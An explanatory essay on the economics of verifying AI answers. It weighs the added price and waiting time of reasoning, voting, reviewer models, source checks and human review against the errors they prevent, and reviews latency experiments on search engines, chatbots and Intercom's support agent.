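# Will users accept slower, costlier AI answers in exchange for verified reliability?

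## What is being traded, and when is a checked answer worth the wait?

AI chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, programs that write an answer piece by piece. A model can send its first attempt straight to the user, or it can work through the problem at more length, look up sources, run tests or pass the draft to a second model before answering. The extra work delays the answer and uses more computing power, which someone has to pay for.

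OpenAI's ChatGPT lets users make part of this choice. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from late 2026, lists five settings: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. The Plus plan goes up to High, and the free plan has a single Think option for harder questions. The University of Colorado's advice on choosing a setting puts the wait in High mode at "several seconds to a minute or more" and recommends it for jobs such as reviewing a contract.

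Suppose a woman uploads her gym contract and asks for the last day on which she can cancel without paying for another year. A fast mode finds the renewal date and answers 30 June within a few seconds. A mode that checks its work rereads the contract, finds a notice period on a later page, and after a minute and a half answers 31 May, with the clause quoted underneath. With most contracts, both modes would give the same date and the wait would gain her nothing. The wait helps when the dates differ, but she cannot tell beforehand when they will. The University of Colorado suggests starting with Instant and moving up if ChatGPT seems to struggle, which works when the failure is visible, but a fluent answer with the wrong date would give her no sign that anything had gone wrong.

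*Verification* means any step that tests an answer before the user relies on it, such as a second model's review, a source check, a software test, a formal proof or a human review. A *checked answer* has gone through verification. *Latency* is the time a user waits for a response, and *time to first token* is the wait until the first piece of text appears. A *token* is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and developers price AI use by the million tokens. A *model router* is software that decides which model, fast or slow, handles each question, so the choice may not be the user's.

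### Slower, more accurate, and backed by evidence

A slower answer is not necessarily a better one. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for writing and advice tasks, and delayed the start of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. The model did no extra work during the delay, but many participants thought it was deliberating.

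Customers also pay for speed itself. The AI company Anthropic sells its model Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens the user sends and $40 per million the model writes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. The slower standard mode is cheaper, but it includes no additional checking.

Accuracy is different from verification. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate working before it answers, which usually makes it slower, costlier and more accurate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on hard mathematics problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, at 10 to 100 times the cost per question and up to ten times the latency. But an error rate describes many answers, so a user still has no way to tell whether a particular one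 is wrong.

A single accuracy score is also not enough to decide how far to rely on a system. *Reliability* is how consistently a system is right across repeated tries and small changes in the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on one try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The first figure is enough for someone who asks one question, but the second is more relevant to a firm that sends the same kind of request all day.

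Evidence lets a user act on a particular answer. It might be the quoted clause in the gym contract, a passing software test or a proof that a computer has checked. Anthropic sells one version as a separate product, *Code Review*, in which several AI agents look for bugs in a proposed software change and a further step tests each suspected bug against what the code does. Every finding comes with a note on why the system flagged it and how it verified the problem. A weaker kind of evidence is a confidence level that matches the system's record, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this match as a part of reliability separate from accuracy, because it helps the user decide whether to act, verify or defer.

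These properties don't always occur together, since a correct answer may have no citation and a wrong one may cite a source that doesn't support it. Buyers who want fewer errors may need a different product from buyers who want to stop rereading everything themselves, though both may ask for "reliability".

### The decision rule

Each way of answering has a total expected cost: its price, plus the user's waiting time at whatever that time is worth, plus the chance of an error multiplied by the loss an error would cause. The checked answer is worth buying when its total is lower. Subtract one total from the other and the condition is

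**(p0 − p1) × L > ΔP + w × Δt**

where p0 and p1 are the error rates without and with checking, L is the loss from an error, ΔP is the extra price, w is the value of the user's time and Δt is the extra wait. The left side is the loss that checking can be expected to prevent. The right side is what checking costs. Dividing the right side by (p0 − p1) gives the break-even loss, the size of mistake above which the check pays for itself.

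Zellinger and Thomson rank models by the same three costs. They define the cost of an error as the smallest amount of money that would make up for it. Their two examples show how much these costs can vary between users. For a hospital taking medical notes, they suppose that an error costs over $100 and a minute of waiting about $1. For an online shop's search box, an error costs perhaps $1, but every extra tenth of a second drives shoppers away.

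The extra price is the least stable part of the trade. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The quarterly ratio ranged from 83 down to about one half, and was lowest when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at a steep discount. The premium therefore reflects competition between sellers as well as the cost of computing. ChatGPT subscribers may give up future questions instead of extra money. OpenAI caps the use of its Pro models, so asking a trivial question leaves one fewer for serious matters.

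### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that checking cuts the error rate from 8% to 2%, adds $0.40 to the price and takes another 90 seconds, and that the user's time is worth $40 an hour. At the Fable 5.2 rate, $0.40 buys 10,000 more tokens of model output. The extra 90 seconds are worth $1.00, so each check costs $1.40 in all. Checking removes six errors in every hundred answers, so the cost per error removed is $1.40 divided by 0.06, or about $23.

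Checking the answer to a trivia question is not worth the wait. If the embarrassment of a wrong answer is equivalent to losing 50 cents, checking costs $1.40 and prevents an expected loss of 3 cents.

If a wrong date would forfeit the full price of a $200 hotel booking, checking the answer saves an expected $12. The wait offsets $1 of that, so the user's *willingness to pay* (the most a buyer would give for a product or an improvement in it) is $11 for the check. If the booking is refundable, a wrong date means perhaps ten minutes of rebooking, worth less than $7, and the check is no longer worth the wait. The value of a check depends on the cost of fixing the mistake, which may have little to do with the booking's price.

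If an error in a legal filing would cost $10,000, the expected saving from checking is $600. Checking would still be worth the wait under almost any plausible change to the other numbers. The rule uses averages, however, and a small firm that could not survive a $10,000 loss would sensibly pay more than the average suggests.

A second round of checking may not be worth paying for, even when the first was. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker who hands a task to an AI system, assumes that early checks catch the obvious errors and that deeper ones, such as redoing a calculation independently or asking an expert, cost progressively more. If a second round costs another $1.40 and cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, its break-even loss is $140. An error in the hotel booking would cost slightly more than that, while an error in the answer to most everyday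 questions would cost far less.

### The user's own checking

The rule so far applies to a user who accepts the answer without reviewing it. Many people review AI output before they use it, and verification can save them some of that work. This saving, the minutes saved multiplied by w, is added to the left side of the rule. In the worked example, a check that saves the user 2.1 minutes of reading covers its whole cost of $1.40 even if it prevents no errors.

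The benefit could be counted twice, though, because a user who rereads everything would have caught some of those errors anyway. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats such checking as a search in which the user is more likely to find an error the longer they look, with diminishing returns. A user who knows the error rate keeps looking until the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time. In this model, a better draft saves the user time but does not lower the rate of errors that remain after checking, unless the draft is already so good that checking it is not worthwhile.

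Lijo's illustration assumes an average of five minutes to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to clean up after one that escapes. Applied to the worked example, this model implies that the user should spend about eleven minutes reading a draft with an 8% error rate and a little over four minutes reading one with a 2% rate. About 0.85% of answers go out wrong with either draft. Including the repairs avoided, verification saves the user seven and a half minutes, worth about $5. Under the simple rule, it would have been worth $24, or 6% of the $400 that 600 minutes are worth. The check is still worth its $1.40 price, but it saves this careful user time without reducing the errors that escape.

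Placing the relevant clause or test result beside an answer makes errors quicker to find, which a better draft cannot do. It then becomes worthwhile to look for rarer errors, and in Lijo's model fewer errors go unnoticed. This is a reason to value evidence separately from accuracy. However, the model makes the demanding assumption that users know the error rate and act on it.

### Waiting at the screen and waiting elsewhere

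Waiting accounts for $1.00 of the $1.40 cost in the example, assuming the user does nothing else while she waits. If she answers an email in the meantime and loses nothing by switching, only the $0.40 remains, and the break-even loss falls from $23 to about $7. Most people lose a little time when they switch, and if she needs 30 seconds to get back into the task, the break-even loss is about $12.

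The length of the wait affects which of these cases applies. According to older research on computer response times, which Tan and colleagues review, a delay of more than about one second interrupts a user's train of thought, and attention drifts at about ten. An eight-second pause is annoying and too short to use. Ninety seconds is long enough to do something else, and a twenty-minute job almost forces the user to. Multiplying w by Δt is therefore only an approximation, since a long wait can waste less of the user's time than a short one if the software lets her leave. A deadline also matters, because a late answer may make the whole task worthless.

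Software design can move a task from one case to the other, lowering the cost of waiting without making the check faster. Reviews by Anthropic's hosted service take 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25. If a developer whose time costs $40 an hour watched throughout, that would add more than $13. Anthropic also offers a review command that developers run on their own machines. It used to run inside the conversation, but now runs in the background by default and reports its findings when they are ready.

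Zellinger and Thomson show how much the price of waiting can affect whether a reasoning model is worth using. On their hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were worth using once an error cost at least 1 to 20 cents, if waiting was free. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to between $10 and $100. (The low and high ends of each range come from different places in the paper.) The models date from 2025 and the exact figures are out of date, but the increase comes from the price of time.

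### What the buyer believes, and what the buyer bears

People decide whether to use the check based on what they believe the error rates are. A user who expects it to cut the error rate by three percentage points, rather than the promised six, has a break-even loss of about $47. She turns down the check on a $30 order, where it would have been worthwhile. Trusting the fast answer too much has the same effect. Someone who thinks the unchecked error rate is 4% expects a gain of only two points, so her break-even loss is $70. Experience corrects such beliefs slowly. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, it takes about 150 audited answers without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is no higher than 2%.

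Lijo also tested the effect of a false belief by having an AI model check short financial briefs against company filings. The model could look up any of nine figures. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up nothing in most reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Based on the times stated in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes a brief but caused 135 minutes of later trouble. One model following stated times is thin evidence about people, but the mechanism is the same as in the rule, since believing that errors are rare makes checking look like a waste.

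The rule's other limit is that L counts only the buyer's losses and leaves out harm to third parties. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which on their figures is one in 1,500, to get $333 per error. That is a fair estimate of what a mistake costs the doctor or hospital, but it leaves out harm to the 1,499 in 1,500 misdiagnosed patients who never sue. A hospital using $333 would buy the check in the worked example, which would save it an expected $20 for $1.40. It would refuse a check with the same effect that cost $30, even if the average misdiagnosed patient lost thousands.

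## What does checking cost, and how many errors does it remove?

The worked example used a hypothetical check that removes three quarters of the errors for $1.40. How close a real check comes to that depends largely on whether it uses information the model did not already have. A model that rereads its own answer can repeat the mistake, while a failed software test or a clause in the contract can show that the answer is wrong.

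### Longer reasoning

Every token a reasoning model writes affects the ones that follow, so the model can break a problem into parts, try a second approach, or go back when two results conflict. The user pays for all of this text and waits while the model writes it.

Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?*, published shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model, gives early figures. OpenAI described the previous model, o1, as up to eight times more accurate on competition programming questions and nearly 40% more accurate on doctoral-level science. MIT researcher Ekin Akyürek said his group's method increased the time for an answer from about five seconds to five minutes. One estimate put o3's cost at $17 to more than $1,000 per task, depending on the version.

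More reasoning eventually stops improving results. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported results on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept. At High effort, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task. At Max effort, it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. A lower price per token also didn't guarantee a lower cost per task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable, but at Max effort it averaged $12.82 per task for nearly the same score that Fable reached for $6.72.

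Most of such a bill is for text the model writes. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through nine tests at maximum effort cost $3,013, or $1.67 per task. The model wrote 42 million tokens at $50 per million, which cost about $2,100.

### Several tries and a vote

Software can send the same question to a model several times and return the most common answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so an error in one may not occur in the others.

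Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent. A majority vote over five tries is right when at least three of them are right, which happens 94.2% of the time. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%, removing about 70% of the errors, but uses five times as many tokens.

If all the tries share the same errors, the gain is zero. Real models probably fall in between. The middle column below assumes that the model gets the same tenth of the questions wrong on every try and makes its other errors at random. The last column covers questions that the model gets right only 40% of the time.

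| Tries | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | Right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% | 29.0% |

When the same errors recur across tries, accuracy can never pass 90%, and most of the gain comes from the first three tries. On questions the model usually gets wrong, voting among its answers makes the final answer wrong more often.

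Voting can cost less than the token count suggests. At Fable 5.2's standard rates, a 2,000-token answer about a 10,000-token document costs 16 cents, and five cost 80 cents. But Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens, instead of the usual $8, to reread text that its servers have recently stored. At the prices Franzen lists, five answers would then cost about 51 cents, including the charge for storing the document. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as dates. It wouldn't work for five legal memos, because they would all differ.

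### Errors that come back

*Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of easy questions, gives some evidence on how often models repeat their errors. Kelly and colleagues found that the best five models could solve the questions, but not consistently. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right every time.

The errors must be concentrated in a minority of questions, because random errors would have caused a larger drop. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy on a single try, about the level of these five, would get all four variants of a question right on four tries each (sixteen answers) only 61% of the time. The actual average was well above that. Voting works best when errors are scattered, so this concentration makes it less effective.

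Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, identifies the two main kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual errors than with text and symbols, probably because the model reasons from what it has already taken from the image. If it has missed a mug, it still starts from the wrong count however long it reasons.

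These figures don't measure the error rate in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they chose failures that would look absurd to a person. Images appear in 58% of the questions, which partly explains why perception makes up so much of the total.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model receives the question, the answer and any source material, then accepts the answer or sends it back. How useful it is depends on the share of wrong answers it catches and the share of good answers it flags by mistake.

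Suppose 80 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. It catches 64 wrong answers, misses 16, and flags 46 of the 920 correct ones. It therefore sends back 110 answers, or 11%, and 42% of those were correct. Of the 890 answers it accepts, 1.8% are wrong, down from 8% before review.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the reviewer caught only 40% of errors, 5.2% of accepted answers would be wrong and most of the flags would be false alarms. The catch rate could be this low when the reviewer is the same model as the author, or one trained on similar data, because the two may miss the same errors. Scientific American describes mixed evidence on asking a model to correct itself, and some studies find that corrections contain the same kinds of made-up claims as the original answers. Many systems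 therefore use a separate verifier trained to grade answers.

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of flags are false alarms. If only 2% of answers were wrong, the reviewer that catches 80% of errors would flag 65 of every 1,000 answers, and 49 of those would be correct. A person handling the flagged answers may start to approve them without checking.

Reviewing is cheap because it is mostly reading, and models charge less for tokens they read than for tokens they write. In the example of the 10,000-token document, a reviewer that reads everything and writes a 500-token verdict costs about 12 cents at Fable 5.2's rates. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, explains that a model can process existing tokens in parallel but has to write new ones in sequence, which leaves much of the chip idle. He estimates that a token read should cost about a third as much as a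 token written, while at Anthropic it costs a fifth as much.

### Sources, tests and proofs

To check an answer against sources, software splits the answer into separate claims and finds a relevant passage for each. A model then judges whether the passage supports the claim. Checking ten claims would cost about 12 cents at Fable 5.2's rates if each required 1,000 tokens of reading and a 100-token verdict. The software can check all ten at the same time.

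Such lookups stopped every wrong figure in Lijo's financial briefs when the model was given the true error rate, but conditions were favourable because every claim was a number with a known place in a company filing. Source checks are less effective at catching omissions. The fast answer about the gym contract relied on a renewal date that was in the contract, so checking the date would not have revealed the mistake, which was missing the notice period on a later page.

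A program can check new code by running it on inputs with known results. If a test fails, the model reads the error message, edits the code and runs the test again. Running a test uses no tokens, so most of the cost comes from the repairs. The wait ranges from seconds to hours, depending on the software. Tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. Anthropic's Code Review, which takes 20 minutes, also looks for other bugs.

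A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. The model writes both the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, the reasoning is correct, and the main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the user meant. Most of the cost comes from writing the formal version, which can be much longer than an ordinary proof. Kelly and colleagues mention a Lean version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. But few everyday questions are precise enough for a formal proof.

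### Human review

At $40 an hour, a person who spends five minutes checking an answer costs $3.33, nearly 30 times as much as the 12-cent model review. The answer may also sit in a queue, so the wait can be much longer than five minutes.

People are most useful as checkers where their errors differ from the model's. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy for most people, so someone who glances at the picture may correct in seconds an error that extra reasoning doesn't fix. People are probably less useful for rechecking long arithmetic.

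A firm can also save human time by having a model review answers first. If people review only the 11% of answers that the model sends back, the average cost of checking falls to just under 50 cents per answer, with 37 cents for their time and 12 cents for the model's review. Even if they correct every error they see, 1.6% of all answers would still be wrong because the model accepted them.

### Checking only the risky answers

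Checking every answer spends most of the money on answers that were already right. Suppose a quick risk score flags 20% of the answers, and these contain 70% of the errors. At the original 8% error rate, 28% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the rest.

The $1.40 check removes three quarters of the errors. Checking everything costs about $23 per error removed and lowers the overall error rate to 2%. Checking only the risky group costs under $7 per error removed and lowers the overall rate to 3.8%. Checking the remaining answers as well would cost about $62 per error removed, which is worthwhile for the $200 hotel booking but not for a $50 mistake. A good system would therefore consider the stakes as well as the risk of error.

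The hard part is finding the risky answers. ChatGPT's router has a similar problem when it chooses between fast and slow models. Franzen describes a setup where a cheaper model does the work and consults Fable when it gets stuck. This helps with problems the cheaper model detects, but it won't consult Fable about a wrong answer it is confident in.

Software can also use disagreement between tries to decide how many to run. A majority vote of five can stop once three answers agree, because the remaining tries can't change the result. If each try is 80% accurate and errors are independent, this gives the same 94.2% accuracy as running all five, with an average of 3.6 tries. To save those tokens, the software must run some tries one after another, which lengthens the wait.

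### Hiding the wait

Five attempts run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, but they still cost as much as five. Separate checkers can also verify different claims in a report at the same time. But a reviewer can't judge an answer until the model has written it, and a repaired program has to run again to show whether the repair worked.

Another option is to show a draft at once and correct it when the check finishes. The gym member would see 30 June within seconds and, a minute and a half later, a visible correction to 31 May with the clause underneath. She loses little time if she is only planning ahead, but the correction comes too late if she closes the app after reading the draft. This method suits text that someone will read for a while, such as a report, but not a payment or an email that goes out immediately. For those, the software can show the draft but hold the payment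 or email until the check finishes.

Faster chips shorten the wait. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) gives a maximum speed of 750 tokens per second for an OpenAI model on Cerebras hardware. At that speed, the 10,000 tokens in the worked example would take 13 seconds instead of 90. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) claims up to eight times the standard speed for a newer model. Both figures are upper limits from companies that sell the chips. Generating text faster also doesn't speed up a slow software test or a human reviewer.

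Anthropic's fast mode can be worth its higher price when the user has to sit and wait for the answer. If writing tokens takes up the whole 90 seconds, running 2.5 times as fast cuts the wait to 36 seconds. The tokens then cost 80 cents instead of 40, but the user's waiting time costs 40 cents instead of $1.00, so the total falls from $1.40 to $1.20. If she can do something else in the meantime, the slower mode is cheaper.

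### Why faster service costs more per token

Erdil's model of serving costs starts with memory. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the billions of stored numbers that make it up. One reading can serve many users at once, so providers group requests into batches. On a single chip, with short texts and a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

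**time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)**

where N is the number of parameters, p is the bytes each one takes up, B is how many bytes the chip reads per second, b is the number of requests in the batch and C is how many calculations the chip does per second. The first quantity is the time spent reading and the second is the time spent calculating. The cost of a token is this time divided by b, since all the requests in the batch share the chip.

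As long as the chip spends more time reading from memory than calculating, adding requests to a batch lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down. On Nvidia's H100 chip, this holds up to a batch of about 300 requests. Beyond that, each extra request lengthens the wait without lowering the cost per token.

A smaller batch can't make the chip read faster. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes at least 21 milliseconds to read from one H100's memory if each parameter occupies one byte. That limits each user to about 47 tokens per second. To go faster, the provider must split the model across several chips that each read a part. The chips then exchange results several times in every layer and are partly idle during these exchanges.

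These delays grow as the provider adds chips. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed, 152 tokens per second, on 24 H100s. That is about three times the single-chip limit, and adding more chips would slow it down. In a simplified version of his model, a token costs about three times as much at top speed as at the cheapest setting. Real networks add to this cost, because large batches have more data to exchange and providers often have to shrink them to keep the service fast.

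Long documents raise the cost further because, for each new token, the chip also has to read the data it has stored about all the text so far. For Mistral Large 2, an older model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil estimates that this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens written when the text is 100,000 tokens long. Checking an answer against one relevant page is therefore cheaper than checking it with an entire archive in the model's context.

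One technique, *speculative decoding*, increases speed without such a large rise in cost. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and the process repeats. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so this checking doesn't make the answer more accurate. Erdil finds that when 80% of guesses are accepted, the technique roughly doubles the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token.

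### Will checking become nearly free?

The token cost of checking short answers may well become negligible, since Du found that prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years. But tokens account for only 40 cents of the $1.40 check, and the rest is the user's time. Even if tokens were free, the break-even loss would fall only from $23 to about $17, unless the software also shortened the wait or let her leave while the check ran.

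Prices for the best models are less predictable. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor. But GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times its predecessor's token price, according to 杨's *性能追平却逆势提价2.5倍*, although OpenAI said it needed fewer tokens and could cost less per task.

Subscribers may not benefit from a price cut. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised savings of up to 45% on Fable 5.1, while some subscribers complained that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. The cut applied to customers who pay by the token. The complaints come from an online forum and do not show how common the problem was.

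Users may also move to longer tasks, where small error rates add up. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can fail most tasks with many steps. If each step has a 3% chance of an error and any error spoils the result, a ten-step task succeeds 74% of the time and a hundred-step task 5%.

If a check after every step catches and fixes 80% of errors, the ten-step task succeeds 94% of the time, which may be good enough. The hundred-step task succeeds 55% of the time and needs a second, independent check at each step to reach 89%. Moving from the short task to the long one therefore raises the number of checks from 10 to 200. The price of a check would have to fall by 95% to keep the total bill the same. At the rate Du found for the cheapest models, that would take nearly five years.

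## How much does waiting put users off?

In the decision rule, a minute of waiting counts as a loss equal to the value of a minute of the user's time. Users may dislike a delay more than that, or hardly notice it. The most direct test is to slow a service for a random group of users while giving everyone the same content.

### Fractions of a second in web search

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports five tests in which Google's search server paused for a fixed time while preparing or sending the results page. A control group got its results without the pause.

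| When the pause came | Length | Duration of test | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the page header | 50 ms | 4 weeks | none reported |
| Before the page header | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After the page header | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After the page header | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After the advertisements | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

These losses are small. With a delay of 400 milliseconds, a person who normally makes ten searches a day would make about one fewer every 17 days. That adds up to a lot of searches for Google, but users still made over 99% of their usual searches.

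The drop in searches grew with time, however. Users with the 400-millisecond delay made 0.44% fewer searches than the control group in the first three weeks and 0.74% fewer in the next three. After Google removed the delay, they still searched 0.21% less, on average, over the following five weeks. They had apparently got into the habit of searching less, which an afternoon-long experiment could not have detected.

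These rates can't be extrapolated to AI checks. A loss of 0.59% for a 400-millisecond delay is about 1.5% per second, and at that rate a 90-second check would eliminate 133% of use, which is impossible. The effect of each extra second must shrink at some point, but Google's delays were too short to show where.

Microsoft ran similar experiments on its search engine Bing, with delays of 50 to 2,000 milliseconds. *Slow Search*, by Teevan, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, reports that users searched less, clicked less and took longer to click, and that longer delays had larger effects. It doesn't give percentages.

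Much bigger numbers circulate in the software industry. Tabacof's *Slower Feels Smarter* (2025) repeats the claims that a half-second delay cut Google's repeat traffic by 20% and that every tenth of a second of delay costs Amazon 1% of its revenue. The Google figure probably comes from a test, also mentioned by Teevan and colleagues, in which Google showed 30 results instead of 10 and the longer page took another half second to load. Because the page's content changed along with its speed, the test can't isolate the effect of waiting. In Brutlag's experiments, which do isolate it, a delay nearly as long reduced Google searches by 0.6%.

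Teevan and colleagues also studied ordinary Bing traffic from one week in January 2013. For each of 4,731 queries, they compared result pages that happened to load quickly with ones that happened to load slowly. As load time rose from about 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, the share of result pages with no clicks went up by 29% for navigational queries, where the user wants a particular website such as Facebook. It went up by 16% for informational queries, where the user wants to learn something. People who did click took 33% longer to do so after navigational queries and 25% longer after informational ones.

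These percentages measure something different from Google's, although they look far worse. A person who doesn't click may try another search, or may have read the answer on the results page. The delays also weren't assigned at random. Slow pages are more common on poor connections and old devices, and people using those may click less anyway. The gap between the two kinds of query may be partly arithmetic too. If informational searches already end without a click more often, the same absolute rise is a smaller percentage increase.

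The effect also levelled off. Teevan and colleagues found no significant difference in abandonment between pages that took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds and those that took 1.3 to 1.5.

### When a pause looks like thought

Tan and colleagues used far longer delays in their chatbot experiment, of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. About half of the participants did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan. The rest did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

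The delay had no significant effect on how often people wrote to the model. Over three tasks, they sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation and 5.1 for advice. But on a seven-point scale, they rated the model's thoughtfulness at 5.76 when it took 2 seconds to reply, 6.09 when it took 9 and 6.11 when it took 20. They also rated the 9-second replies as more useful than the 2-second ones (6.44 versus 6.19). The usefulness ratings for the 20-second replies did not differ significantly from either.

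Participants credited the slower model with care, but they did not trust its information more. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, NYU Tandon's summary of the experiment, raises the concern that people may trust slow systems too much. The trust ratings don't support that concern, but they come from a single general question at the end of the session. A better test would plant errors in the replies and see whether people catch fewer of them after a long wait.

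Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 45% wrote that it made little or no difference and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% found the wait frustrating or disruptive. Only five people described using the time productively, for instance to plan their next question, and all five had the nine-second delay.

Tan and colleagues' experiment may understate how much waiting puts chatbot users off, because its participants had a reason to stay. Each was paid $4 for a session that typically took 25 minutes and was told to finish it in one sitting. Giving up would probably have meant losing the money. The extra waiting was also modest. Participants sent fewer than six prompts each, so those with the longest delay waited about 100 seconds more over the session than those with the shortest.

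The experiment was also too small to detect losses like Google's, the largest of which was 0.6%. With about 80 people per delay and the variation in prompting that Tan and colleagues report, a difference of less than about 15% would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Finding no change in prompting therefore rules out a large drop in use, but not the small, gradual one that Brutlag measured.

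### A support agent that counts silence as success

In late 2024, Intercom, a customer-service software company, tested delays on people who were free to leave. It added 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to a random 10% of conversations with Fin, its AI agent, which answers questions from other businesses' customers. Intercom was studying its own product, and Tabacof, who wrote up the research, works there.

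The share of conversations that Intercom counts as resolved rose by as much as 2 percentage points. Tabacof also writes that latency increases "deflections", without defining the word. In customer support, a deflection usually means an enquiry that never reaches a human agent. A deflection saves the business money whether the customer got a good answer or gave up.

Intercom's definition of a resolution has the same weakness. It includes "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer receives an answer with sources, leaves no feedback and doesn't ask for a human. A customer who gets tired of waiting and closes the window can therefore count as a resolution, and Tabacof notes that they may never have read the answer. He had expected delays to increase assumed resolutions for this reason, and assumed resolutions accounted for most of the rise.

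"Confirmed" resolutions, in which the user clicks a button saying that the answer helped, rose by about 0.4 percentage points at the longer delays, although he had also expected these to fall. Negative feedback did not increase. People leaving could explain a drop in complaints, but it can't explain the rise in positive feedback if the rate covers all conversations, including those of people who left. Tabacof attributes the rise to slower replies seeming more human or more effortful, which fits the thoughtfulness ratings in Tan's experiment. Intercom found similar results in two further tests, one on an older and faster bot that didn't use a language model.

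The positive effect is small, though, and only 1% of conversations had the 20-second delay. Customers' satisfaction ratings did not clearly change. When Intercom tested detailed updates on what Fin was doing before it answered, confirmed resolutions fell slightly. The updates should have helped if customers had simply wanted evidence of effort.

Intercom charges businesses for each resolution, so by its own measure it could have earned more by slowing Fin down, but it made Fin faster. By March 2025 the median time to first token was 7 seconds, 60% below its peak. Tabacof says this is because the businesses that pay for Fin want the best possible experience for their customers, who are the ones waiting.

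### Waiting for a better result

In all these experiments, users gained nothing from the extra seconds. Teevan and colleagues also asked people about *slow search*, in which a search engine takes minutes or hours to find better results than it could in a fraction of a second.

In the researchers' first survey, 141 Microsoft employees described the last search that had taken them more than one query, on which they had spent a median of 10 minutes. The researchers asked how long the employees would have waited for the engine to find the best possible response by itself while they did other things. The median answer was 5 minutes, compared with 1 minute for a response that was merely acceptable.

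Under the decision rule, people should have accepted a wait longer than the search it replaced, because ten minutes of searching by hand takes up ten minutes, while a wait in the background takes up very little of their time. Only about a quarter of them did. Their comments suggest a reason, since 41% said they would wait longer if they knew that the results would be what they needed. The question included that assumption, but they apparently didn't believe it.

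People said they would wait only 3 minutes for the engine to do an important search, against 5 minutes for a less important one, even though they had spent 15 minutes on searches they called very important and 5 minutes on the others. Urgency doesn't seem to be the reason, since people with urgent searches said they would wait slightly longer than people with no deadline. Teevan and colleagues think that people are less willing to hand over a search when it matters. The difference is based on guesses by 141 people at one company, and the paper reports no significance test for it. If the difference is real, the users with the most to gain from a check are also the least willing to wait while software does it.

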